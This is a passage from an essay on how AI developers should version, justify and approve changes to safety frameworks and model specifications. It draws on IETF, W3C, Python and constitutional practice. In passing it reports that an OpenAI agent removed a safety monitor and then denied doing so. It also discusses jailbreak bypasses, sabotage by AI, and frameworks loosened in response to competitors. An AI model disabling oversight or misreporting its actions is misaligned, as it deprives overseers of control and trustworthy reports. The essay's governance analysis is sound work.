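| The council must also publish a notice of each suspension | There is a new duty | 1.2.0 |
| "Three bypasses within 30 days" becomes "two within 7 days" | Quick repeats trigger the rule sooner, but slow ones may not trigger it | 2.0.0 |
| A "successful bypass" must now yield complete instructions, where any restricted content used to count | Fewer events count | 3.0.0 |

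The fourth edit tightens the rule in one way and loosens it in another. It lowers the threshold from three bypasses to two, but bypasses on days 1, 12 and 25 would have triggered the old rule and don't trigger the new one. A mixed change like this has to count as a loosening, or an author could hide any concession behind a small improvement. Zhu codes mixed changes as weakened in his own measurements. The fifth edit changes only a definition elsewhere in the document, so whoever assigns the version number has to check every rule that uses an edited term.

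Under this scheme, Anthropic's version 2.2 would have been 3.0.0, and anyone who reads only major releases would have opened it.

The version number does not show the size of a change. A release that abandons ten constraints raises the first number by one, as does an edit to one footnote. Developers could address this by also giving each constraint its own version number, so readers could see that they had loosened DEP-014 twice and left its neighbours unchanged. A company might also put off a sensible loosening because a new major number looks bad, or save up several and release them together. Delaying a sensible loosening would be a real drawback, though companies would probably find new major numbers less embarrassing if they became common.

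### When the author picks the wrong number

Suppose whoever makes the fifth edit wrongly calls it a clarification and releases it as 2.0.1. A reader who opens only major releases will skip it, and is worse off than with a plain date, which doesn't indicate whether an edit loosens or tightens the specification. How well the numbering scheme works therefore depends on how reliably wrong labels are caught.

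One counterexample is enough to refute a patch label. For example, if attackers on two consecutive days get the model to give most but not all of a forbidden procedure, version 2.0.0 requires the council to act and 2.0.1 doesn't, so the edit was a loosening. Anyone with access to both texts can make this argument. It works less well on vague rules, because people may disagree about what the old text required.

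Someone other than the author should assign the version number, and if the author disagrees, the higher of their two numbers should stand. If the developer learns after release that 2.0.1 should have been 3.0.0, it should leave 2.0.1 in the archive with a notice attached and republish the same text as 3.0.0. Renumbering the old file would again leave two documents under one name.

Authors can also mislabel a change in good faith. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which may well be what it had always intended, and said that the edit did not significantly change the policy. But researchers could become twice as productive without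 doubling the rate of progress, for example if they were short of computing power, so Anthropic probably ruled out the stricter reading. It is safer to give such a clarification a major version number and explain that the intention hasn't changed.

The IETF had a similar argument over the replacement for RFC 2026. The *WG Action* notice announcing the working group limited it to "narrow updates" to the IETF's process documents. In June 2026, the cryptographer Bernstein (2026) objected that an older document required members to resolve disagreements by "open review and discussion", while the merged text required open discussion only "where appropriate". Another participant, Eliot Lear, replied that RFC 2026 already permitted this. Bernstein answered that the provision in RFC 2026 concerned a different situation and didn't contain those words.

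According to the minutes of a July meeting of the IETF (2026), the editors had removed text about non-public discussion in response to Bernstein but planned to restore it, because RFC 2026 had never required every discussion to be public. The chairs also proposed relaxing the group's charter, since a strict reading would have stopped the group from correcting even an outdated email address. A promise to change nothing of substance is evidently hard to define, even for professional rule writers. But the phrase "where appropriate" reads like a loosening, and under the scheme above the editors would have to number it as one unless they could show that the old rules already allowed the exception.

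## Classifying a proposed change and making the case for it

When Bernstein and the IETF's editors argued over the phrase "where appropriate", they had no agreed test for whether an edit changed the rules. The W3C sorts every change to a published standard into a class that determines how much review the change gets.

### The W3C's classes of change

W3C's *Process Document* (2023) defines five classes. The first two count as editorial and the next two as substantive.

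| Class | What it covers | Review before the W3C republishes the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Markup | Broken links, style sheets and invalid code, with no change to the text | None, beyond the working group's request |
| 2. Wording | Typos, or an example that clearly conflicts with a rule | No technical review, but one vote against in the working group blocks this route |
| 3. Conformance | Any change to what complies with the standard, short of a new feature | At least 60 days of review by the W3C's members, answers to all comments, and evidence that the change works in practice |
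| 4. New features | New elements, functions or rules | As for class 3 if the standard was open to new features from the start; otherwise a new document that begins again as a first draft |
| 5. Registry | Entries in a table of values that the W3C maintains separately | Whatever the registry's own rules require |

W3C's newer process, which took effect on 18 August 2025 (W3C, 2025), keeps the main division between editorial and substantive changes. Under *Process 2025* (Daoust, 2025), a working group can decide on editorial changes by itself, but substantive changes also need approval from W3C staff and a review by the member organisations. Rivoal (2025) noted on a W3C mailing list that the draft also kept the restriction on new features.

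AI developers could usefully copy two of the W3C's rules about borderline cases. A change isn't editorial if anyone doubts or disputes that it preserves the meaning. A change that resolves an ambiguity isn't editorial either, because it decides whether something complies when that was unclear before. Under these rules, Anthropic could not have treated version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a minor update. Zhu traced 61 commitments through that revision and found that four had become weaker and one was new.

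The W3C's classes don't distinguish changes that loosen a standard from changes that tighten it. Class 3 includes both edits that make a compliant program non-compliant and edits that do the reverse. This makes sense for the web, where either kind can stop two programs from working together. In a safety specification, however, tightening adds protection and loosening removes it. The W3C also makes it harder to add a feature than to remove one. A developer that copied this rule would need more review to adopt a new safety constraint than to delete an old one.

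### A test for direction

Zhu's method for comparing safety frameworks provides the missing test, which counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six dimensions of a commitment. A change in any dimension can tighten or loosen the commitment, but real cases of loosening illustrate the dimensions best. All the examples below come from Zhu's comparisons, except the one on disclosure.

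| Dimension | What can change | Example of a loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the commitment covers | OpenAI added a footnote under which models derived from one below its "High" capability threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures |
| Threshold or trigger | When it applies | Microsoft now discusses improvements to its framework at least every twelve months, where it used to do so every six |
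| Actor | Who has to act or check | xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders attack-test its safeguards |
| Obligation strength | How firmly it binds | OpenAI's promise to keep enabling external research and government access became a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation |
| Disclosure | Who learns what | Anthropic guarantees its unredacted Risk Reports to 200 employees, where it used to share them with all regular-clearance staff |
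| Consequence | What must follow from a result | Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |

Zhu ranks the strength of obligations on a four-step scale. "Must", "will", "commit to" and plain present-tense statements of practice are at the top. "Intend", "aim" and "expect" come next, followed by "may", "could" and "consider", with "recommend" and "encourage" at the bottom. In Bradner's IETF vocabulary, however, RECOMMENDED means the same as SHOULD, which is stronger than MAY. Zhu's order suits safety frameworks better, because a company that recommends a practice to its industry hasn't promised to follow it. A developer that adopts the IETF's keywords should avoid RECOMMENDED.

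Zhu decided against using this scale alone because most of the material changes he found altered scope, actor or consequence. For example, Meta could keep the word "will" in every sentence and still release a model that it would have withheld under its old framework.

Each commitment is then classified as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. Mixed changes count as weakened. Meta's revision was mixed because the new text requires strong evidence that the mitigations can withstand attack but also permits a release that the old text ruled out.

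"Relocated" means that a commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Relocation can hide a loosening. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy said the company expected independent testing of its security by expert attackers "who are industry-renowned". Zhu found the nearest equivalent in a separate compliance document, which describes security controls, less specifically, as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anyone who proposes to move a constraint should therefore classify the new wording as well as the move. An addition can also loosen a specification if it creates an exception to an existing rule.

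To test how consistently these categories can be applied, Zhu had a language model repeat the whole classification three times. On outcomes, agreement between the runs was 0.90 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two other models came close to his final codes on a sample of fifty changes. But all of these models were versions of Claude, and no second person classified the changes independently. A developer's lawyer and an outside safety researcher might agree less often, particularly about vague commitments.

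Zhu designed the test for safety frameworks. A behaviour specification needs a seventh dimension, the authority level of each rule.

### The October 2026 Model Spec

All of this applies to OpenAI's revision of 29 October 2026, because it loosened some provisions and tightened others. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the revision's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules and began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

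The clearest loosening concerns side effects, the changes an agent makes on the way to finishing a task, such as deleting files or sending messages. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI put control of side effects first among the ways to limit the damage from a model's own errors. The rule had root authority, but OpenAI has now made it a user-level principle and said so in its changelog. Mowshowitz was sad to see the rule demoted, although the answer he got from Anthropic's Opus model was that the change made no functional difference, given what users could already do.

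Opus is probably right about ordinary cases, since a user could presumably always approve a particular side effect, such as deleting some old log files. But a user-level rule also lets users tell an agent not to worry about side effects at all. The change therefore counts as weakened on the authority dimension, even if few users ever do this.

The main change that tightens the constraints is a new section on human oversight. GPT must support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, make its actions easy to follow, and report evidence that it or another system is misaligned. OpenAI also added a note that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step. Mowshowitz welcomed the section. According to Constantin, OpenAI had disclosed only a week earlier that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

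Mowshowitz objected more strongly to the loss of "love humanity" and "be curious". Both had been whole sections with user-level authority. Some trace of them remains, but OpenAI described the cut as deleting style guidance. Mowshowitz denied that loving humanity is a matter of style and would have given both sections more authority. OpenAI's own ranking supports him, since the 2025 version treated tone and style only as guidelines but gave these sections the same authority as truthfulness. It is debatable whether "love humanity" was ever a constraint, because it is hard to name a response that it clearly forbade. But OpenAI should have argued that point, and calling the sections "style" made the argument look unnecessary.

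He also disliked two changes to the explanatory text. When OpenAI explains what root-level rules are for, it now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on privacy and breaches of the law. It has also merged two sources of risk, misaligned goals and execution errors, into "failures originating with GPT". Neither edit directly alters a duty, but both could make it easier to demote another root rule about physical harm later, because less of the document would count against the change.

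Mowshowitz noted that the red lines were the same and judged the two versions similar. He may be right about the document as a whole, even though the rule on side effects is now weaker. Developers should classify each change separately, because judging the whole revision at once allows a new section on oversight to offset a loosening elsewhere.

### A footnote that Anthropic called minor

Anthropic's footnote of May 2025 clearly weakened the ASL-3 security standard by excluding more insiders from its scope. The word "sophisticated" makes the exclusion sound narrower than it was, because version 2.2 of the policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. They were people who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Anthropic didn't say how many employees that included.

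The new footnote took effect on 14 May. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first deployment under the ASL-3 standard according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic had therefore reduced the standard's requirements just before it first had to meet them.

Anthropic argued that the main danger from chemical and biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers of automated AI research mostly involved sabotage by the AI itself.

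The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but theft is a bigger risk than it allows for. If one employee stole and published the weights, everyone would have an unguarded model. The argument about research is weaker, because a model that can do a researcher's work would be valuable to a competitor or a government that stole it.

The timing may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company applied the standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed it. People who check their security against a standard for the first time may well find that it was badly drafted, but they may also find that they can't meet it. The public record doesn't show which happened here. Anthropic could have settled this by stating whether its security on 13 May met the old footnote.

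### What a Python proposal has to contain

Python's developers require anyone proposing a change to answer questions like this in advance. Under PEP 1, which governs the proposal process, the author has to explain why the existing language doesn't solve the problem. If the change would break existing programs, the author also has to describe what will break, how badly, and what to do about it. A proposal that neglects either part may be rejected outright. The author also covers any security implications and records which ideas were considered and rejected, and why, so that people don't repeat the same argument a few years later.

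The steering council can also accept a proposal with conditions. PEP 703, by the engineer Sam Gross, proposed a version of Python without the global interpreter lock, a mechanism that lets only one thread of a program run Python code at a time. Removing the lock lets programs use several processor cores at once, but it slows down some ordinary code and can break add-on modules. The council accepted the proposal in October 2023, on the condition that the rollout be gradual and that the council could reverse the whole change if it proved too disruptive. The new version would begin as an experiment, then become a supported option, and only later, if at all, the default.

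PEP 779 set the conditions for moving from experiment to supported option. The new version could be at most 15% slower than the standard one and use at most 20% more memory, and its programming interfaces had to be stable and documented. The council approved the move in June 2025 and postponed deciding whether to make the new version the default.

This is a good way to make a risky change, except that the criteria were set too late. Gross and his co-authors wrote them in PEP 779 well over a year after the council had accepted the project, when they already had measurements of its speed, so they had little reason to choose a limit that their own work would fail. An AI developer that loosens a constraint on a trial basis should set the criteria before the trial begins.

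### A heavier burden for loosening

Python's process treats all proposals much alike. A safety specification needs to ask more of someone who wants to loosen a constraint than of someone who wants to tighten one, and a simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that a constraint is needed, *H* the harm from going without it if it is needed, and *C* the cost of having it if it isn't. Going without the constraint is the better choice only if

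*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* < *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If dropping a needed constraint would do 99 times as much harm as keeping an unneeded one, dropping it is justified only if *p*, the probability that it is needed, is below 1%. Someone who wants to drop the constraint must therefore show that it is almost certainly unnecessary, while someone who wants to add it only has to show a real chance that it is needed. For a rule about tone, where the two mistakes do similar harm, the burdens are about equal.

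Nobody knows these quantities precisely, which is another reason for caution. A developer usually saves money or time by loosening a constraint, so its estimate of *p* is more likely to be too low than too high.

A serious objection to making constraints hard to loosen is that constraints can themselves do harm. A model that refuses too much will turn away legitimate biologists, and an evaluation schedule that is too tight can produce worse evaluations. If developers expect to be stuck with bad constraints, they will write fewer constraints or make them vague enough to evade. Loosening should therefore carry the heavier burden of proof only for constraints that guard against severe harm, and the proposer must be able to meet that burden with evidence.

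The form below adapts the parts of a PEP to this purpose. The example is a proposal to amend the invented rule DEP-014 so that the Safety Council must act after five, rather than the current three, successful bypasses of a safeguard in 30 days.

| What the proposer supplies | Example |
|---|---|
| Old and new text, with the outcome on each dimension | "Three" becomes "five"; the threshold is weaker and everything else is the same |
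| Motivation, with evidence from the rule's use | The rule applied eight times last year, and in six of those cases every bypass used the same trick |
| A case that the old text covers and the new text doesn't | Attackers find four different bypasses in one week |
| Compatibility with other rules and promises | The published safety case assumes that the council acts after three bypasses |
| Security implications | Attackers have longer to use a bypass before anyone has to respond |
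| Rejected ideas, including smaller changes | Count repeated uses of one trick as a single bypass |
| Pending decisions that the change would affect | A released model has had four bypasses this month, so the change would cancel an action that is now due |
| Trial period, criteria and what happens at the end | Six months; the limit returns to three unless the council renews the change, and at once if a bypass causes harm |

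On this evidence, reviewers should send the proposal back. Counting repeated tricks once would deal with six of the eight unnecessary alarms, and the council would still have to act when attackers found four different bypasses. The entry on pending decisions also gives reviewers a reason to ask why the proposal has arrived this month. Anthropic's footnote would have needed an entry on pending decisions too.

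A trial isn't suitable for every proposal to loosen a constraint. Python's experimental version was a separate download, so people who didn't want the risk could avoid it. People who might be harmed by a loosened safety constraint usually have no such choice, and ending the trial won't undo every harm. If someone steals a model's weights while security is relaxed for a six-month trial, restoring the old rule won't recover the weights.

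A proposal to tighten a constraint should need only the old and new text, a compatibility check and an estimate of the downsides. In an emergency, the developer should be able to tighten a constraint immediately and complete the form afterwards.

### When competitors are less careful

Some developers have written frameworks that let them loosen their safeguards if a competitor takes greater risks. OpenAI's framework, as Zhu summarises it, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities (the two levels that call for safeguards) without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

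Google DeepMind's version 3.0 allows deployment decisions to take account of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Zhu found no such provision in version 2.0. He classified the change as a weakening, even though it added text.

Anthropic explained its reasoning most fully. Its previous policy had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. In version 3.0, it argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by "arguing that the risks imposed by our systems in particular are relatively lower" than they would look in isolation. If it does so when the industry's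 overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

The argument's strength depends on the kind of harm. If a competitor's model will already explain how to make a particular weapon to anyone who asks, a second model that does the same may add little danger. The argument fails for harm that a model might cause by itself, such as sabotage. Suppose each of two developers has an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe of this kind. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so the second developer adds 4.75 percentage points, almost as much as the 5 it would add if the first developer posed no risk.

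These clauses can also let developers weaken their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose three developers block 99%, 97% and 90% of attempts at some dangerous misuse. The most careful cites the least careful and relaxes its safeguards until they block 91%. It is still more protective than the least careful, as OpenAI's conditions require, but it now lets through nine attempts in a hundred instead of one. The second developer makes the same argument and also drops to 91%. The third no longer looks unusual, and when it slips to 85%, the others can follow it to 86%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the condition, and each step looks small compared with the risk that all the developers already create.

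OpenAI and Anthropic also deal with uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI has to confirm that the situation has changed before it loosens any safeguards, so they stay in place when there is doubt. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong case for its own safety. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell, and when it does, neither promise to delay applies. OpenAI's wording puts the burden of proof in the better place. Anthropic's can also raise standards, since the company promises a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost.

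A developer that wants to keep a clause like this can limit the damage by adding three entries to the proposal form. The first should identify the competitor's release and the evidence that its safeguards are weaker. The second should state that the loosening expires when the competitor improves its safeguards or withdraws the model. The third should compare the proposal with competitors' safeguards as they stood on a fixed date, before any developer had invoked such a clause. Otherwise a company could justify a loosening by citing one that a competitor made in response to the company's own earlier loosening.

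## Deciding who may approve a change

A proposal form makes a weak case harder to hide, but someone still has to read it and have the power to reject the change. If the people who want to loosen a constraint also decide whether to loosen it, the form will mostly lead them to write better justifications. The IETF, Python and the W3C separate proposing from deciding in different ways, and they give objectors different options after a decision goes against them.

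### Rough consensus at the IETF

The chair of an IETF working group may ask people in a meeting to hum for or against a proposal. The hum helps the chair gauge opinion but doesn't decide the matter. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains this habit as a reminder that the IETF doesn't vote.

Resnick advises chairs to ask whether anyone can't live with a draft, and why, rather than whether everyone is happy with it, because any engineering choice disappoints somebody. The group must then address each reason by changing the draft or explaining why the flaw isn't worth fixing. For example, an engineer may object that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y. If others answer that they already have working code similar to X and that Y is untested, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the engineer still prefers Y.

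Rough consensus depends on whether the group has dealt with objections, not just on how many people take each side. A hundred supporters may fall short of it if five objectors have found a flaw that nobody has answered. This limits what a company can gain by packing a meeting with its staff, because five supporters may still achieve rough consensus if their hundred opponents give no sound reason. If an objector gives up out of exhaustion, the group still has to answer the objection. Resnick also rejects deals in which two people stop objecting to each other's proposals, since these leave both flaws in the document.

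This approach suits safety specifications because one security engineer may be the only person who has noticed what loosening a constraint would permit. But it depends heavily on the chair, who judges whether the group has really answered an objection. The IETF therefore gives other people two chances to intervene.

Before the steering group (the IESG) decides on a draft, it issues a last call, inviting comments from anyone for at least two weeks, or four if the draft didn't come from a working group. Someone who thinks a working group chair misjudged the consensus can appeal to the area director, the IESG member who oversees that group, then to the whole IESG, and then to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate technical committee. A final appeal, to the trustees of the non-profit Internet Society, is only for claims that the rules themselves are inadequate. According to the IESG's *Statement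 on the Conflict Resolution and Appeals Processes* (2025), RFC 2026 still governs these disputes. BTW Media's *RFC 2026 and the rights of an objector* points out that an objector can also appeal against a refusal to process an appeal.

The IETF's draft replacement for RFC 2026 keeps the existing two-month limit for appealing a decision after it becomes public. It sets no fixed deadline for ruling on the appeal, because the IETF values genuine agreement over speed. An open-ended wait is tolerable for a protocol that companies can decline to implement. In a safety framework, a loosened constraint could do harm while an appeal is pending, so a developer should keep the old text in force until it has ruled on the appeal.

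### Python's elected council

Until 2018, Guido van Rossum was Python's "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title that let him settle any argument about the language. That year, developers argued for months over PEP 572, a proposal for a new operator, `:=`, that stores a value in the middle of a larger expression. Supporters wanted to avoid repetition, and opponents thought the operator would make code harder to read. Van Rossum co-wrote the proposal and also accepted it. Days later he stepped down without naming a successor, writing that he never again wanted to fight so hard for a PEP and find that so many people despised his decisions.

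The core developers drew up several alternatives, including a new single leader, a council of outsiders and a system with no central authority. In December 2018 they voted for the five-member steering council. Under PEP 13, its governing document, the council can accept or reject any proposal but should seek consensus first and use its formal powers as little as possible. The core developers elect the council after each yearly release, and no more than two members may work for the same employer. They can remove a member or the whole council by a two-thirds vote of no confidence. They also need a two-thirds vote to change PEP 13, so the rules about who decides are harder to amend than the language.

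PEP 13 provides no separate appeal against a decision on a proposal. A core developer who disagrees can try to change the council's mind or vote for different members. This works because the voters also do much of the work on Python, so the council needs their goodwill. An AI company's staff don't elect its executives, so a safety council modelled on Python's would need some other protection, such as a rule that the chief executive can't remove members for refusing a change.

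### Formal objections at the W3C

The W3C also used to rely on one person, Tim Berners-Lee, who ruled on formal objections to decisions himself or through staff acting for him. Since 2023, a panel called the W3C Council has ruled on them.

An objector has to give reasons and should suggest a change that would resolve the problem. W3C staff then look for a compromise. If they haven't found one within 90 days, they start forming a council from the chief executive and the members of two standing committees, most of whom the member organisations elect. The council can exclude people whose involvement would make the decision unfair. It upholds or overrules the objection and explains why in a report, to which dissenting members can add their own opinion. If 5% of the member organisations support an appeal, the whole membership votes on the decision.

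An AI developer could copy most of this. The valuable features are that people who didn't write the change rule on disputes about it, and that they have to explain their ruling in writing.

### Who approves changes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's rule for amending its Responsible Scaling Policy has barely changed since *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quoted it in 2024. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board can therefore hear the Trust's objections and approve the change anyway. The policy doesn't require the board to publish the Trust's advice. The same rule applies whether a change corrects a typo or abandons a safeguard.

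Version 3.2 gave the Trust its powers over external reviews of Risk Reports and a right to regular briefings, and Anthropic kept them in version 3.4. But they concern how Anthropic applies the policy, not how it amends it. Anthropic also promises to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so the public may learn of a loosening on the day it takes effect.

The Trust has more influence through its power over appointments. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned stock market listing, describes the trustees as financially disinterested and says they can elect and remove a majority of the board. In practice, a vacancy can remove that majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) counted seven seats that October, including four for the Trust to fill, one of which was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the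 Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the board had split evenly on an amendment to the safety policy, the chief executive who proposed it would therefore have decided whether it passed.

The listing would add another limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's appointment of one of its four directors, or that director's removal without alleged misconduct, and put the matter to an employee vote. The Trust can therefore be sure of filling only three of the seven board seats as it wishes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thought it looked like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

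Replacing directors is a poor defence against erosion. The trustees might dismiss a director who voted to abandon the whole policy, but they are unlikely to do so over a change to a footnote, which would already be in force by then. The Trust also gets advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). That could give the trustees time to object, though an edit to a safety policy might not require notice.

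Anthropic could fix much of this by requiring the Trust's consent, instead of only consultation, for any change that loosens a constraint. It already requires the Trust's approval for some Risk Reports.

OpenAI's procedure for the Model Spec is more open to its own staff but less visible to outsiders. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that dozens of people had contributed text, and that they could often reach real consensus once they wrote down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. This is close to Resnick's advice to ask for the reasons behind an objection. But OpenAI described the people who approve the final text only as "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders", and gave no required margin or route of appeal. When OpenAI demoted its rule on side effects that October, outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone responsible for safety had objected, or what answer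 they had received.

### Entrenchment in constitutions

Constitutions deal with a similar problem, because the politicians who amend them are often the people they restrain. Most use entrenchment, which makes some provisions harder to amend than ordinary law.

Under Article V of the US Constitution, two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the state legislatures can call for a convention to propose one. Three-quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50, then have to ratify it. Only 27 amendments have succeeded since 1789. The high margins matter, but so does the states' separation from Congress, which can't remove a limit on its own power unless legislatures or conventions in 38 states agree.

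Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers for any amendment and forbids some amendments altogether. No majority can abolish the protection of human dignity, the principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into federal states. The drafters had seen in March 1933 that a two-thirds requirement is little protection if someone can choose who votes. Parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws by itself, and the vote reached the required two-thirds after the government had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding.

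Article 79 also allows amendments only through a law that expressly changes the text. Under the previous constitution, parliament could depart from a provision by a two-thirds vote without changing its wording, so readers couldn't tell which parts still applied. Safety frameworks need the same rule against unwritten exceptions.

An entrenched provision is still vulnerable if the amendment rule is easy to change. A company could first lower the required majority from two-thirds to a simple majority and then loosen the constraint under the new rule. The IETF's draft process closes a similar loophole. It lets the IESG waive a procedural requirement for a particular specification, but not the requirements of openness, fairness and consensus, the right of appeal, or the section on waivers.

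AI developers probably can't make a provision unamendable. Germany's constitutional court can strike down an amendment that breaks Article 79, but no court would stop a company from withdrawing its framework and publishing another under a new name. The closest practical substitute is to give an independent body real power to reject changes.

### A tiered rule for safety specifications

The approval a change needs should depend on what the change does. The table shows one way to arrange this for a developer with a seven-member safety council and an independent outside body. The figures are invented, but the requirements should get stricter in roughly this order.

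| Change | Council votes | Public notice before it takes effect | Outside consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | None, if two reviewers other than the author agree that no duty changes | None | None |
| Tightening | Four of seven | None | None |
| Loosening | Five of seven, after written answers to all objections | 30 days | The outside body can veto the change during the notice period |
| Loosening a core constraint | Six of seven, in two votes 90 days apart | 90 days, between the two votes | The outside body must approve the change |

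Core constraints are the few that guard against mass casualties or a loss of human control over AI. The table should also count as a core constraint, to stop a company from weakening the approval procedure before weakening the constraints it protects. Someone other than the author of a change assigns it to a row, and disputed changes go in the stricter row. For example, raising the trigger in the invented rule DEP-014 from three bypasses to five is a loosening, so it would need five votes, 30 days' notice and no veto.

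High voting margins protect less than they appear to when the voters all work for the same company. Suppose each of the seven council members has a 30% chance of wrongly supporting a harmful loosening. If they judge independently, the loosening has about a 13% chance of passing when four votes are required, 3% when five are required and 0.4% when six are required. But if they all follow the chief executive, who is wrong 30% of the time, the chance is 30% whatever the margin. Also requiring the consent of an outside body with the same error rate would reduce the chance to 9%, provided that its mistakes were independent of the council's. In a company with a strong leader, requiring outside consent therefore protects more than requiring two extra votes.

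Notice periods let outsiders find problems, and they also make it harder to schedule a vote for when a change has enough support to pass. In March 2025, Germany's outgoing parliament loosened the constitutional limits on borrowing a week before the first meeting of the newly elected parliament, in which the parties in favour would no longer have had two-thirds of the seats. A second vote after 90 days gives a council's membership time to change and lets members hear from people who weren't at the first vote.

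### Entrenched mistakes

A rule that blocks harmful changes will also block good ones. Suppose each member of a seven-person council independently has an 80% chance of recognising that a loosening is justified. The change would pass 97% of the time if it needed four votes, but 58% of the time if it needed six. Founders can also entrench something terrible. Article V of the US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress prohibit the import of enslaved people.

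Developers should therefore keep the list of core constraints short and entrench the protections, not the methods for achieving them. For example, in 2024 Anthropic stopped having its board approve evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. A board can reasonably insist on testing, but it shouldn't have to vote each time engineers improve a test. Each core constraint should also have a fixed review date, so that someone has to check whether it is still right.

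A company may believe it can't keep a commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, concludes that a company does better, on balance, to admit its limits than to maintain promises it won't honour. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Its main point is right, since a promise that nobody intends to keep misleads the people who rely on it. But a company can be honest about a broken commitment without having sole power to cancel it. It can disclose the breach at once and leave the constraint in the text while the outside body considers the amendment.

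### Change through interpretation and exceptions

If amending a text is too hard, people find ways to change how it is applied without amending it. From 1937, for example, the US Supreme Court interpreted Congress's constitutional power over commerce between the states much more broadly than before, which let the federal government regulate factory labour across the country without an amendment. Whether or not the result was good, people reading the Constitution couldn't see the change in its text.

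Anthropic did something similar on a small scale. Its first policy specified placeholder tasks for testing how well models could act on their own. Anthropic replaced the tasks without amending the policy, and acknowledged in 2024 that an ambiguity in the text "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update". It believed the new tests were better, and it disclosed the change. But an interpretation can loosen a constraint just as easily, and the Responsible Scaling Officer both interprets the policy and proposes amendments to it.

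Interpretations of the specification should go through the same procedure as edits to it. A ruling that makes a constraint require less than a reasonable reader would have expected should need the same votes, notice and consent as an edit that loosens the constraint, and the developer should publish the ruling beside the text. This would be too slow for every small question, so staff need some freedom to settle routine cases, with a public log that lets others challenge their decisions.

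Exceptions need similar treatment. When the IESG wants to waive a procedural rule, the IETF's draft requires it to publish the reason, the exact provision involved and the alternatives it considered, then allow at least four weeks for comments. The IESG must also consider what precedent the waiver would set and how narrowly it could be drawn.

Four weeks is too long in some emergencies. If a new disease were spreading and a model refused to help hospital laboratories identify it, the developer would need to loosen a constraint within hours. The tiered rule could allow this if the chief executive and one member of the outside body agreed. The change would be public from the first day, and the old text would return automatically after 14 days. But emergencies can be hard to end. US presidents have kept renewing the national emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979. A developer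 should therefore have to use the full procedure to extend an emergency change, and shouldn't be able to loosen core constraints through the emergency procedure.

### Letting the public take part

Some researchers would like an outside body to include ordinary citizens. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) proposed a process in which citizens suggest provisions for a national AI model's constitution and a committee decides on them. They tested the idea in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens, some honest and some malicious, and a 50-seat committee. Half the seats went to the model's developers and half to citizens drawn at random.

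In each of 100 rounds, citizens made 20 proposals. Honest citizens mistakenly proposed something harmful 5% of the time. Honest committee members judged a proposal correctly 85% of the time, and a proposal passed if at least half the committee voted for it. A run counted as a success if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless.

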